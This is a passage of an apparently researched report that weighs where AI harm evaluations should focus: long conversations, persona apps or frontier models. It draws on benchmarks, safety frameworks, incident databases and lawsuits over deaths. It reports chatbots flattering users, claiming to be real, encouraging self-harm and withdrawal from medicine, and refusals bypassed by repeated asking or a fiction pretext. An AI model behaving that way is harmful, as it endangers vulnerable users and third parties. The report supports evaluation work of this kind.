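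Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) give numbers on length in *EUDAIMONIA*, a benchmark from the University of Southern California and the University of California, Berkeley. They used WildChat, a public collection of conversations whose users got free access to ChatGPT in return for sharing what they wrote. From 1.4 million English opening messages, they picked out 322 casual ones to which ChatGPT's reply broke one of nine rules. The rules forbid such things as flattery, invented life experiences, and failing to say "I am an AI" to someone who treats the chatbot as a person. AI models rewrote other WildChat messages to produce 647 more.

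Huang and colleagues sent these messages to 26 models from six companies, through developers' interfaces or by running open-weight models themselves. Each model received the message alone, with no system prompt. Claude Opus 4.6 then judged whether the reply broke the rules that the message was likely to test. The researchers also took 229 real WildChat conversations of two to five turns, in which ChatGPT's first reply broke no rules but a later one did, and had 16 models write their own replies at each turn. Here are the results for six of those 16 models.

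| Model | Rules broken, opening message only | Rules broken, two to five turns |
|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.7 | 13.8% | 20.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 19.2% | 24.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 28.6% | 42.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 30.7% | 55.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 30.8% | 64.7% |
| GPT-4o | 39.9% | 37.5% |

Claude Opus 4.6 looks better than GPT-4o on opening messages but far worse in conversations. Claude Opus 4.6 was also the judge, so bias towards itself can't explain its worse result in conversations. The two columns don't isolate the effect of length, because the conversations contain a different mix of rules and give a model more chances to fail. A model fails a check in the second column if any of its replies breaks the rule. The models ranked in a fairly similar order overall in both columns (a rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean identical order).

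In a smaller experiment, Huang and colleagues tested three older models on 90 opening messages, then had another AI model play the user for three more exchanges. When a model's first reply broke a rule, the model broke that rule again in 82.4% of cases. When the first reply was clean, the model broke the rule later in 45.9% of cases. The first reply is therefore informative, but a clean one is not a reliable sign of later behavior. Some of the later failures after clean replies may be due to chance, because in a separate check, rewording a message without changing its meaning reversed the verdict in 21.9% of comparisons.

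A model can break one of these rules without hurting anyone. Huang and colleagues say they measure behaviour that earlier research links to risk, and some of the rules are debatable. One forbids prolonging a conversation beyond what the user asked for, and the judge's instructions list "I'm always here for you" as an example of a violation. Yet Judd and colleagues criticised a model for not inviting suicidal users to keep talking. A model could improve its *EUDAIMONIA* score by becoming more reserved and do worse by the clinicians' standard.

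### Persona apps stay untested

Supporters of the first view can fairly reply that making conversations with Claude longer doesn't change the product being tested. Neither mpathic nor Huang and colleagues report testing a persona app. *EUDAIMONIA* filters out role-play, and adults may override its default rules by asking for a character. WildChat's public release also excludes conversations identified as coming from minors. These decisions are sensible, but together they exclude users like the 15-year-old girl on a role-play app.

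Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues (2025) came closer in *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions*. They collected 18 real cases in which a chatbot was linked to severe harm, such as suicide or psychosis, and turned them into 2,160 scenarios by varying the person's age, sex, income and circumstances. They tested Sao10K's Euryale, an open-weight model fine-tuned for role-play, alongside GPT-5, Llama 4 Maverick and Gemma 3. Another AI model graded replies from all four and judged that 37% made the user's situation worse. The researchers gave this judge the scenario but not the earlier conversation, so that it would assess each reply independently. As a result, it could not detect compositional harm. Euryale by itself also lacks the character description, memory and filters that an app would add.

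The second view is compatible with testing persona apps in long conversations, which if anything matter most for those products. But realistic tests cost more. At 10 to 15 turns each, mpathic's 300 role plays produce 3,000 to 4,500 replies per system, which trained clinicians have to read. On a fixed budget, an evaluator using this method can test fewer systems than one who sends single questions, so acting on one view leaves less money for acting on the other. Software that plays the user and grades the replies would make realistic tests much cheaper, if it behaves enough like a real person.

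### Scripted, simulated and real users

The simplest method is a script. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) gave 15 models the same 30 messages from a user who slides from odd experiences into psychosis. This makes the comparison fair, but the scripted user gets worse whatever the model writes, while a real person might calm down after a good reply or close the app after a bad one.

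A simulated user who reacts solves that problem but creates another, because each model then has a different conversation. Researchers try to keep such users realistic by basing them on real people. *Lost in Delusion* (2026), for example, draws its characters from 40 sources about real cases. That makes a character's background plausible, but the character's messages are still an AI model's guess at what such a person would type. Ibrahim and colleagues warn that simulations can flatten and misrepresent marginalised groups, who may be among the people evaluators most need to understand.

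Experts can play the user instead. A team led by Luke Nicholls at the City University of New York created a user named "Lee", whose interest in simulation theory grew into delusion over 116 turns. IBTimes UK reports that when Lee described suicide as a form of transcendence, Grok 4.1 Fast praised his clarity and readiness. *SimAI* (2026) automated this kind of test with 42 simulated users and the Nicholls team's scoring method. GPT-4o was the riskiest of the three models tested and Claude Opus 4.5 the safest, and the failures resembled those the experts had found. *SimAI* acknowledges that further tests are needed to show whether its findings carry over to expert role-play and real conversations.

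For now, simulated users are probably more useful for comparing models than for estimating how often a model fails. Even the choice of grader affects the estimated failure rate. When Huang and colleagues had three AI models grade the same replies, the graders ranked the tested models in almost the same order, but one found up to 12.8 percentage points more rule-breaking than another. Evaluators can use a ranking to choose between two assistants, but they need rates to compare the harm from assistants with the harm from persona apps.

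Real conversations avoid the problem of invented users but have other limits. In the multi-turn part of *EUDAIMONIA*, real people wrote the messages, but they were replying to ChatGPT, not the model under test. Collections of delusional conversations start from people who were already in trouble, so they can't show how common such trouble is. Ibrahim and colleagues point to research that combined millions of ChatGPT conversations with repeated surveys of the same users, which comes closer to measuring harm but depends on data that companies rarely share. They also suggest experiments with volunteers to find out which chatbot behaviours change what people believe, feel or do. Evaluators could then use short, cheap tests to look for those behaviours in many more apps.

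## The view that the most capable models should be tested first

Cheap tests of many apps would still mainly cover harms that have already happened. People who hold the third view worry more about harms that haven't, such as an amateur starting a pandemic with an AI system's help. They expect frontier models to be the first able to give such help.

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) set out much of the reasoning in *International AI Safety Report 2026*. They narrowed this edition to "emerging risks", those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, including biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI systems. They also describe an "evidence dilemma". Because AI improves quickly but evidence about its risks arrives slowly, a government that acts early may adopt rules that don't work, while one that waits for proof may act too late. They don't recommend policies, and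 they present their work as a complement to studies of AI's broader effects.

AI companies have written a similar priority into their frontier safety frameworks, which describe how they plan to manage catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examined 12 of them. Most of the companies track two to four kinds of risk, typically weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. xAI's threshold for misuse is more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism. One user's suicide, though irreversible, falls far below these thresholds.

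### Harms with no past cases

Aviation and nuclear power became safer partly by learning from accidents. Stelling and colleagues doubt that AI companies can rely on this, because some accidents could be global or irreversible, and because dangerous capabilities may appear before anyone has built safeguards. Incident records contain no pandemic caused by AI. An evaluator who chose what to test by counting past incidents would therefore give pandemics no weight, which is clearly a mistake.

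The usual remedy is to multiply each harm's severity by its probability. Suppose there is a 1 in 10,000 chance each year that an AI system helps cause a disaster that harms a million people. That averages 100 victims a year over a very long run, though almost every year would have none. If persona apps gravely harm 50 people a year, the disaster looks twice as important, although it has never happened.

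The result depends almost entirely on the probability:

| Yearly chance of the disaster | Expected victims a year | Compared with 50 from persona apps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10,000 | 200 times as many |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | Twice as many |
| 1 in 20,000 | 50 | The same |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 | One-fiftieth |

Nobody can measure this chance by waiting. No such disaster has happened in the roughly four years since ChatGPT came out, but if the yearly chance were 50%, there would still be a one-in-sixteen chance of four years without one. Showing with 95% confidence that the yearly chance is below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 years without a disaster, and the technology would have to stay the same throughout.

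An alternative is to split the disaster into steps and estimate each one. xAI's framework lists five steps by which someone might use AI to make a biological or chemical weapon, but it doesn't estimate them. Estimating the steps separately helps experts see where they disagree, but their disagreements multiply when the estimates are combined. If one expert's estimate is three times another's at each of five steps, their final answers differ by a factor of 243, which is more than enough to move the disaster from the top of the table to the middle.

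Stelling and colleagues found that none of the 12 companies expresses the risk it will tolerate as severity multiplied by probability. OpenAI defines severe harm but doesn't say how likely that harm would have to be for the company to consider it unacceptable. Cohere leaves out nuclear risks and AI systems that replicate themselves, partly because it considers research on their likelihood immature. Uncertainty about probability can therefore lead one company to exclude a risk that others focus on in their testing.

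The harm a test prevents also differs from the expected harm. If testing frontier models lowered the chance of the invented disaster by a tenth, it would save 10 expected victims a year. If testing persona apps led their makers to prevent half of the 50 injuries, it would prevent 25. There is some evidence that frontier tests change what companies do. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 after tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. The developers acted before any attack, as supporters of this view would want, but nobody knows whether the safeguards prevented one.

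The lack of past cases is a good reason to test for catastrophic harms, but a weaker reason to test for them first, because it also means there is no data showing how large those harms are.

### One repair, many products

Many products run on a small number of models. Bengio and colleagues warn that a fault in one model can spread to every application that depends on it. Supporters of testing frontier models first can argue that a repair can spread in the same way. For example, 500 apps might use one model through its developer's interface, and the model might give teenagers dangerous advice about dieting. If an evaluator finds the fault and the developer corrects it, all 500 apps could improve at once. Evaluators who tested each app separately would have to find the same fault 500 times.

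This works best when the developer runs the model. The companion in *Mikasa* uses OpenAI's interface, so a repair by OpenAI could reach it without any work by the app's maker. But Bengio and colleagues point out that developers of open-weight models cannot recall them or make anyone install an update. If the 15-year-old girl's app runs on a copy of Llama that its maker downloaded last year, a repair to Claude won't help her, and a repair to Llama won't help until the maker switches to the new version. The maker would then train that version on romantic role-play, which might undo the repair.

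Developers can try to make an open-weight model safer before they release it. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which removing harmful material from the training data was ten times as effective against malicious fine-tuning as defences added later. This approach suits weapons risks, because it is hard to get laboratory instructions from a model that never learned them. It is much less suited to companion chatbots, because a character can agree with a girl's plan to stop eating without any specialist knowledge, and a developer could hardly remove every example of agreement or affection from the training data.

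Separately developed models may also share weaknesses, because they seem to process information in similar ways. A fault in a closed model is therefore a reason to test open-weight models for the same fault, but it doesn't show that they have it.

### How much warning frontier tests give

Open-weight models trail the frontier, so tests of today's best models may show what capabilities cheap apps will soon have. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, makes this argument about cyberattacks. The lag gives defenders time to prepare before anyone can download models with similar capabilities but without the same safeguards.

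AISI measured the lag by giving open and closed models the same tests. The models had five attempts at each of 70 short tasks. They also attempted a simulated attack on a company's network, with 32 steps that AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well on the short tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On the simulated network it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. In 2025, AISI had measured lags of six to ten months.

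The most recent estimate, from 3 December 2026, is in Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), which uses an index that combines several capability tests. Raschka measured how long before the release of each open-weight model's weights a publicly available closed model had first reached the same score. The leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. By 3 December its score was 93 days behind, because another 29 days had passed. Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, was 175 days behind at release.

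Other groups have measured different skills. *Open-weight models* collects estimates by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Barry's *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months* describes one of them in more detail. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) includes an estimate based on the length of the tasks models can complete.

| Source | Date | What it compares | Lag |
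|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General capability | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General capability | 4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Cyberattack skills | 4–7 months |
| Mozilla | September 2026 | Length of tasks completed | About 4.4 months |
| Epoch AI | September 2026 | Reasoning about furniture assembly from photos | About 7 months |
| Barry | October 2026 | Cyberattack skills | 6–7 months |
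| Raschka | December 2026 | General capability | 64 days at release, 93 days on 3 December |

These figures don't form a trend, because the tests and counting methods differ. For early warning, the lag at release matters most, since that is when an app's maker can start using the model. By that measure, evaluators who tested the closed model on its release day had about two months before Kimi K3.1 Pro matched its general capability. Evaluators may have more time if a developer lets them test a model before release.

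A lag of a few months can still mean a large difference in ability. CAISI, a US government body that evaluates AI models, judged GLM-5.2 "significantly less capable" at cyberattacks than the strongest closed American models. Epoch AI compares the average gap in general capability since January 2026 to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

A small company may not run the best open-weight model, which can be expensive to host. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware matched the performance of frontier models within a year. Testing frontier models first might therefore give closer to a year's warning than two months' before a cheap app has similar capabilities.

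However, frontier tests don't show how apps will treat a user in crisis, though they might show that the apps will soon have new capabilities, such as more convincing voices or better memories. Z.ai trains GLM separately from Anthropic's Claude, so Claude's reply to a suicidal user does not predict GLM's four months later. AISI cautions that its cyber results do not support conclusions even about other capabilities.

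Kentucky's complaint against Character.AI describes conversations from 2025, when frontier models were much weaker than they are now. If older models can already encourage a user to starve herself, testing the newest ones first also can't warn of that harm in advance.

Even for cyberattacks, evaluators need to test open-weight models directly. AISI found that safeguards barely hindered its tests of them. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused a task, but AISI got past the refusals by asking again a few times. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the fixes, at roughly $1,000 each. Yet The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the White House's voluntary reviews for cyber risk cover certain closed frontier models and, so far, no open-source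 ones. Nobody can withdraw an open-weight model after its release, so someone worried about catastrophe has good reason to test it beforehand, even if it isn't the most capable model available.

### Learning from harm after release

Testing for harms that have never happened depends on guessing them correctly, so a company also needs a way to notice harms it failed to guess. Stelling and colleagues checked whether the 12 frameworks provide one. They adapted 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and weighted each by importance. They scored every framework from 0%, for no mention, to 100%, for the highest standard. One researcher scored each criterion first, and two others reviewed all the scores. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

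The scores for learning after release were mostly very low:

| What the framework should describe | Companies at 10% or below | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| A process for spotting new kinds of risk after release | 9 of 12 | 50% (Meta and Cohere) |
| A way to add those risks to the company's risk models | 10 of 12 | 75% (Meta) |

Even Meta's process starts only when a model could carry out a threat scenario from beginning to end. Stelling and colleagues worry that this would miss harm at lower levels of capability. The process would probably also miss a user who becomes dependent on a character, since the scenarios are about catastrophes. Google DeepMind's framework became less specific during the study. An earlier version listed misuse incidents among the evidence the company should monitor, but a later one refers only to "post-market monitoring".

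The researchers scored published commitments, and a company may do more or less than it promises. They also measured the frameworks against an ideal they call aspirational, so a score of 18% doesn't mean a company manages 18% of its risks. Their organisation, SaferAI, helped write G42's framework, which came third. Anthropic's scores are out of date because the company replaced its framework in February 2026. Still, the frameworks give outsiders little reason to expect that injuries to users will change what most of these companies test for.

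### Whether the views conflict

Someone can believe both that a frontier model might help cause a pandemic and that a companion app is hurting teenagers today. Bengio and colleagues themselves discuss companion apps. They say the apps have tens of millions of users, and that a small share of those users show signs of growing loneliness and less social contact. AISI already funds research on both dangers.

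The two kinds of testing compete for money and, to some extent, for staff. They probably compete less for specialists, because a virologist who checks laboratory instructions can't easily replace a clinician who reads conversations about suicide. But engineers who build tests could work on either kind, and a government institute has limited influence to use in persuading companies to cooperate. How to divide a budget between the two kinds of testing depends on what harm each extra test would prevent.

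A real conflict arises if "first" means that evaluators must finish testing frontier models before they turn to apps, because new frontier models keep coming out. According to Raschka's dates, Anthropic alone released three Claude Fable models between June and early December 2026. An evaluator who always started with the newest model could spend every month testing new releases and never reach the app the girl was using.

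## Where harm has been recorded: incident databases and lawsuits

Evaluators deciding whether to test an app like the girl's can start with the harm people have already reported. Public incident databases hold thousands of reports, often with little detail. Lawsuits are much rarer, but they name the product and often quote the conversations.

### How three databases find and count incidents

The AI Incident Database depends on volunteers. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) counted 5,866 submissions, 84% of them from 123 named contributors. Most contributors send in news articles they come across, and an editor decides whether each one describes an incident. In *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*, McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022) briefly define an incident as an alleged event of harm or near harm that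 implicates an AI system. By then, the database had a backlog of submissions that didn't qualify, because a risk becomes an incident only once a specific event has occurred.

Under the AI Incident Database's *Editorial and Research Guide*, editors check that the harm would not have happened without the AI and that a later lawsuit about the same event has not been recorded as a second incident. With a suicide, editors have to decide from news reports whether the death would have happened without the AI, a question that a court might spend years on. The AI Incident Database adds to its rules as unfamiliar cases arrive.

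The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs an automated monitor of news about AI incidents and hazards. According to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models then sort the AI-related events into incidents, hazards (events that could plausibly lead to harm) and unrelated news. The software processes news in four-day windows, so an article published a week after the first can create a second entry for the same event. When Mengesha and colleagues checked, the monitor held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards, while the AI Incident Database held 1,460 incidents. The OECD acknowledges that its monitor probably captures only some of the incidents worldwide, and it is developing a way for people to submit incidents directly.

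The third database is AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies). *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a hand-picked collection from public sources. AIAAIC covers algorithms and automation as well as AI, and it includes controversies, so an entry need not describe an injury.

These differences greatly affect the totals. Mengesha and colleagues searched two of the databases for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or suicidal thoughts in a US user, or failed to discourage them. For 2025, the AI Incident Database had 12 matching entries. Six were about individuals, three were about safety tests and three were about the problem in general. One of the general entries drew on OpenAI's figures for users who show signs of suicidal thinking. Mainly because of that entry and one other, the estimated number of harmful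 conversations ranged from 10,014 to 110,025.

The OECD monitor had 77 matching entries for the same year, but three individual cases remained after the researchers removed duplicates and general accounts. Anyone who quotes a number of chatbot incidents should therefore explain what they counted.

### 1,331 incidents involving children

Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, used all three databases to study harm to people under 18. They found 1,331 incidents, of which 1,143 came from the OECD monitor, 141 from AIAAIC and 47 from the AI Incident Database. For each incident, they recorded the harm to the child, any harm to the wider public, and the one failure that led most directly to the harm.

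| Main failure | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Deployment: how people designed, introduced or supervised the product | 779 |
| Misuse | 297 |
| Model behaviour or technical fault | 196 |
| Privacy and data handling | 59 |

The deployment group includes 146 incidents of over-reliance or misleading human-like design. One is the death of a 14-year-old Florida boy who had talked for months with a character on Character.AI. Jiao and colleagues point out that no single reply in such a conversation has to cross a safety threshold, so this may be a case of compositional harm.

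Deployment failures outnumber model failures by almost four to one. This seems to favour testing products, though the count depends on difficult judgements about how to classify each failure. Two researchers coded the incidents independently and then settled their disagreements. On a sample of 150 incidents, their agreement about the type of failure was 0.67, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Agreement about the type of harm was slightly better, at 0.73. Both scores are below 0.80, the usual threshold for firm conclusions, and Jiao and colleagues call their results on failures provisional.

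A model-level test may be able to catch some "deployment failures." The researchers' example of a deployment failure is My AI, the chatbot that Snap added to Snapchat in 2023, which discussed unsuitable topics with accounts registered to 13-year-olds. They attribute this mainly to deployment because Snap put the chatbot in an app that many children use. But an evaluator could test for the same fault by telling the model that the user is 13 and raising the same topics. The 779 incidents therefore can't all be counted as harms that model tests would miss.

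Many of the 1,331 incidents have nothing to do with chatbots. In one, a school's weapons detector flagged a bag of crisps as a gun, and police handcuffed a student. Others involve TikTok's recommendations or self-driving taxis. Jiao and colleagues did not record which company or product was involved, so their data can't be used to tell whether persona apps harm more children than general-purpose assistants do.

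### Children who never used the app

The most common specific harm in the study was sexualization (AI-made or AI-altered sexual images of minors), with 316 incidents. Another 131 involved sexual exploitation, such as distributing or selling the images. Together these make up a third of the total.

In 2023, students at a secondary school in Almendralejo, Spain, used a commercial app to turn ordinary photographs of girls they knew into fake nudes, then shared the images in messaging groups. The girls had never used the app, so evaluators who ask only how an AI product treats its users would not count them.

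Age checks on users are also of limited help here, because an adult could make the same images. To protect the girls, the app would have to refuse to make the images at all. Evaluators can test for this by asking image tools to undress pictures of fictional adults, but they would have to include the tools that people use to make such images. Jiao and colleagues cite repeated findings that users of openly released image models had generated child sexual abuse material. Modified open-weight models may therefore account for a larger share of the harm from images than of the harm from conversation. Nobody can work out that share from these data, because the researchers did not record which model was involved or whether the child had used it.

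### The companies that incident reports name

*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) examines whether companies warn investors about the harms their AI causes. It merges the three databases into a list of 9,001 incidents from January 2016 to September 2026. The focus on investors limits the main analysis to the 1,901 incidents involving companies that file reports with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). In half of these, the company did not disclose that type of risk either before the incident or in its next regular filing.

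OpenAI is outside the 1,901 because it doesn't file with the SEC. But in the wider data, it was linked to more incidents than any SEC-registered company except Alphabet, Google's parent, though Allmendinger and colleagues don't give a percentage. An earlier count, in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025), found that OpenAI had deployed the system in 20 incidents in the AI Incident Database, or 3%, fewer than Tesla, Facebook, Google or Amazon. The two counts follow different rules, so they can't show how fast OpenAI's share has grown.

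Neither count shows which type of product is most dangerous. A company can rank highly because it has many users or products, or because journalists write about it. Five companies (Alphabet, Meta, Tesla, Amazon and Microsoft) account for 76% of the 1,901 incidents, and Allmendinger and colleagues warn that the databases overrepresent large, English-speaking companies.

The databases are least informative about deliberate misuse, such as fraud or fake sexual images. This is the largest group in the full list, with 3,828 incidents, but in 1,706 of them the researchers could not identify any company that provided or deployed the AI. If criminals often use obscure apps or downloaded models, many of those cases could be among the 1,706.

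Allmendinger and colleagues also tried including companies that had supplied a component, such as the general-purpose model in another firm's product. This added only 53 incidents to the 1,901, ten of them involving Meta as the supplier. The low Meta count is some evidence that modified copies of Llama weren't behind much of the reported harm, but a reporter may have no way of finding out which model an app runs on. The count also excludes open-weight developers that don't file with the SEC, such as DeepSeek.

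### Deaths linked to chatbots

Lawsuits avoid some of these gaps because relatives who sue a chatbot company have to name the product. The table covers 19 cases in which relatives, reporters or a court witness linked a death to someone's conversations with a chatbot. The list is incomplete, and its entries are allegations and press accounts, not court findings that a chatbot caused a death.

| Date of death | Who died | Product | Basis and legal status | Model |
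|---|---|---|---|---|
| By March 2023 | Belgian man in his thirties | Chai | Widow's account to the press | Fine-tuned open-weight |
| November 2023 | Girl, 13, Colorado | Character.AI | Family sued; settlement January 2026 | Proprietary |
| February 2024 | Boy, 14, Florida | Character.AI | Mother sued; settlement January 2026 | Proprietary |
| February 2025 | American woman, 29 | ChatGPT | Parents found the conversations | Proprietary |
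| February 2025 | Woman, 32, Maine, killed by her husband | ChatGPT | Psychologist's testimony about the husband | Proprietary |
| March 2025 | Man, 76, New Jersey | Meta's character "Big sis Billie" | Press reports | Uncertain |
| April 2025 | Adam Raine, 16 | ChatGPT | Parents sued August 2025 | Proprietary |
| April 2025 | American man, 35, shot by police | ChatGPT | Press reports | Proprietary |
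| May 2025 | American man, 19, overdose | ChatGPT | Press reports of his chat records | Proprietary |
| June to August 2025 | Four American males aged 17, 23, 26 and 48 | ChatGPT | Lawsuits on behalf of all four | Proprietary |
| August 2025 | Woman, 83, Connecticut, killed by her son, who then killed himself | ChatGPT | Her estate sued December 2025 | Proprietary |
| October 2025 | American man, 36 | Gemini | Father sued | Proprietary |
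| By November 2025 | American man, 40 | ChatGPT | Mother sued January 2026 | Proprietary |
| 2025 | Canadian woman, 24 | ChatGPT | Mother sued June 2026 | Proprietary |
| February 2026 | Woman, 31, Seattle, epileptic seizure | ChatGPT | Parents sued October 2026 | Proprietary |
| April 2026 | Lebanese boy, 15 | ChatGPT | Parents sued | Proprietary |

The lawsuit over the 14-year-old's death progressed further in court than most. His mother alleged that he became intensely attached to a character based on Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*, and that after he mentioned suicide the character urged him to "come home". In May 2025 a federal judge refused to dismiss the case and declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. The judge did not rule on whether the mother's account was true.

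A trial might have resolved that, but CNN reported in January 2026 that Character.AI and Google had agreed to settle with families in Florida, Colorado, New York and Texas. The terms are secret. Kentucky has brought a separate suit over harm to its residents, and its allegations are also unproven. Character.AI's reported bankruptcy may make a ruling less likely. In the United States, a bankruptcy filing normally pauses private lawsuits against a company, though a state can usually keep enforcing its laws.

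Adam Raine's parents allege that ChatGPT gave their son information about suicide methods over several months, discouraged him from confiding in his family and offered to draft a suicide note. OpenAI denies responsibility, saying that ChatGPT directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, that he had been suicidal for years before he used it, and that he had misused the product. But the company has acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations, and supporters of the second view want evaluators to test for this weakness.

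The suit that the Seattle woman's parents filed in October 2026 describes a different kind of failure. She felt that her epilepsy medicine was slowing her thinking and asked ChatGPT about taking less. Her parents allege that it encouraged her and wrote a plan lasting several weeks, and that by the end she was taking none. An evaluator might find this fault with one well-chosen question about epilepsy medicine, without simulating months of companionship.

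The table leaves out cases in which someone is accused or convicted of using a chatbot to prepare an attack on other people. For example, two people died in a shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. The accused gunman had asked ChatGPT about guns, ammunition and timing. Florida's attorney general opened a criminal investigation into ChatGPT's role in April 2026, and the widow of one victim sued OpenAI the following month.

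A teenager in Wales who murdered his mother in October 2025 had asked DeepSeek's chatbot which weapon to use. It refused at first, then answered when he said he was writing a book about serial killers. DeepSeek's models are open-weight, but he used the developer's own general-purpose assistant, so this case did not involve a fine-tuned persona app either. The victims of these attacks, like the girls in Almendralejo, were not the users.

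### Persona apps among the deaths

ChatGPT features in 14 of the 19 cases and Gemini in one, so general-purpose assistants account for 15. The other four involve AI characters, two of them on Character.AI, one on Chai and one on Meta's platforms. Evaluators regularly test the models behind ChatGPT and Gemini, so these deaths don't support the claim that people are mostly harmed by apps that evaluators ignore.

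These records support the narrower claim about fine-tuned open-weight models even less, with Chai as the only clear example. Vice reported in 2023 that the company had built its chatbot on GPT-J, an open-weight model from the research group EleutherAI. A Chai co-founder told Vice that it would be inaccurate to blame EleutherAI's model, because Chai's own work had made the chatbot more emotional and engaging. If the widow is right about the chatbot's part in her husband's death, this is the process that supporters of the first view describe. Chai later added crisis messages, but a Vice journalist could still get the app to describe suicide methods by asking directly.

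The New Jersey case may be a second example. The chatbot Big sis Billie repeatedly told a 76-year-old man, who had begun having episodes of confusion earlier that year, that it was real and gave him an address to visit. He fell on his way to catch a train and died of his injuries. Like Meta's user-made characters, Big sis Billie may have run on a modified Llama. AISI's *RealityTest* measures whether chatbots claim to be real.

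Character.AI probably isn't an example, because both deaths happened before it moved towards other firms' models in August 2024. The two cases still support a broader version of the first view, that evaluators should test persona apps whatever model they run on.

The line between persona apps and assistants is also less clear than the table suggests. The 29-year-old woman had confided in a ChatGPT therapist called Harry. The man shot by police believed he had been talking through ChatGPT to a conscious being called Juliet. According to his father's lawsuit, the man who used Gemini thought he was on a mission to free his "sentient AI wife". Users can turn an assistant into a companion without a companion app. These cases are a reason to test assistants the way people test companions, with characters and long conversations, which is close to the second view.

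The first three deaths all involved persona apps. From 2025 onwards, 15 of the 16 cases involve a general-purpose assistant. ChatGPT's growing audience or Character.AI's added safeguards could explain this shift, but reporters and lawyers may also have started to look harder at OpenAI. The counts are also not adjusted for number of users, and ChatGPT has many times more users than any persona app.

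### Small apps in the record

According to Mengesha and colleagues, a harm must pass six stages to appear in an incident database. It must be detectable, someone must recognise AI's role, a record must survive, someone must report it, the database must pick up the report, and the report must fit the database's definition. The chances of passing each stage multiply. For example, if each harm from a famous chatbot had an 80% chance of passing each stage, about 26% of those harms would reach the database (0.8⁶). If the chance were 50% for an obscure app, under 2% of its harms would (0.5⁶). One recorded case from the app would then represent as many actual harms as about 17 recorded cases from the chatbot.

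The percentages are invented, and the gap is probably smaller for deaths, because people look for a cause when someone dies. But they may not find the chatbot. The parents of the 29-year-old woman discovered her conversations with Harry five months after she died. Relatives of someone who used a little-known app might not recognise its name on a phone, or think to open it.

Lawyers also have reasons to prefer suing large companies, because lawsuits are expensive and a small developer in another country may be hard to find and unable to pay. The lawsuits are also connected. The Social Media Victims Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project together brought several of the lawsuits against OpenAI in November 2025. Preparing one case against a company makes the next easier to bring, so ten lawsuits against OpenAI are not ten independent pieces of evidence about where harm occurs.

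Companies rarely disclose incidents themselves. Of the 1,901 incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues studied, the companies involved reported only 33 (1.7%) in their filings. Those are large public companies with legal duties to investors. A small private app maker has no such duty and even less reason to publicise an injury.

Location also seems to affect which incidents are recorded. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* found that 46.9% of AIAAIC's incidents were in the United States, compared with 6.5% in the United Kingdom and 5.9% in China. Americans use a lot of AI, but they seem unlikely to suffer eight times as much harm from it as people in China.

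Media interest can also change from year to year. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts reports into 14 themes, including child safety and cyberattacks, and finds that some get a growing share of coverage, while others shrink or come and go. More reports of deaths linked to chatbots since 2025 could therefore reflect more deaths, more media attention, or both.

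Kumar and colleagues measured how much the choice of sources can change a result. They catalogued incidents involving AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks using software tools. In their main group of 336 records, 24% involved actual harm rather than a demonstration that harm was possible. The figure rose to 40% when they removed the ten websites that had supplied the most records. They conclude that such a catalogue can help evaluators find kinds of failure that tests leave out, but can't be used to estimate how often systems fail. The table of deaths can also help evaluators find these failures, but not estimate how often they happen.

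For these reasons, small persona apps could be doing serious harm without appearing in the record. The lack of reports doesn't show that they are, because an app that harms nobody also produces no reports. The bias is also weaker for large persona apps such as Character.AI, which has had plenty of attention from reporters and lawyers. If large persona apps were causing most chatbot deaths, more of those deaths would probably have become public by now, so the uncertainty is mainly about the small apps.

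### Harms without a date

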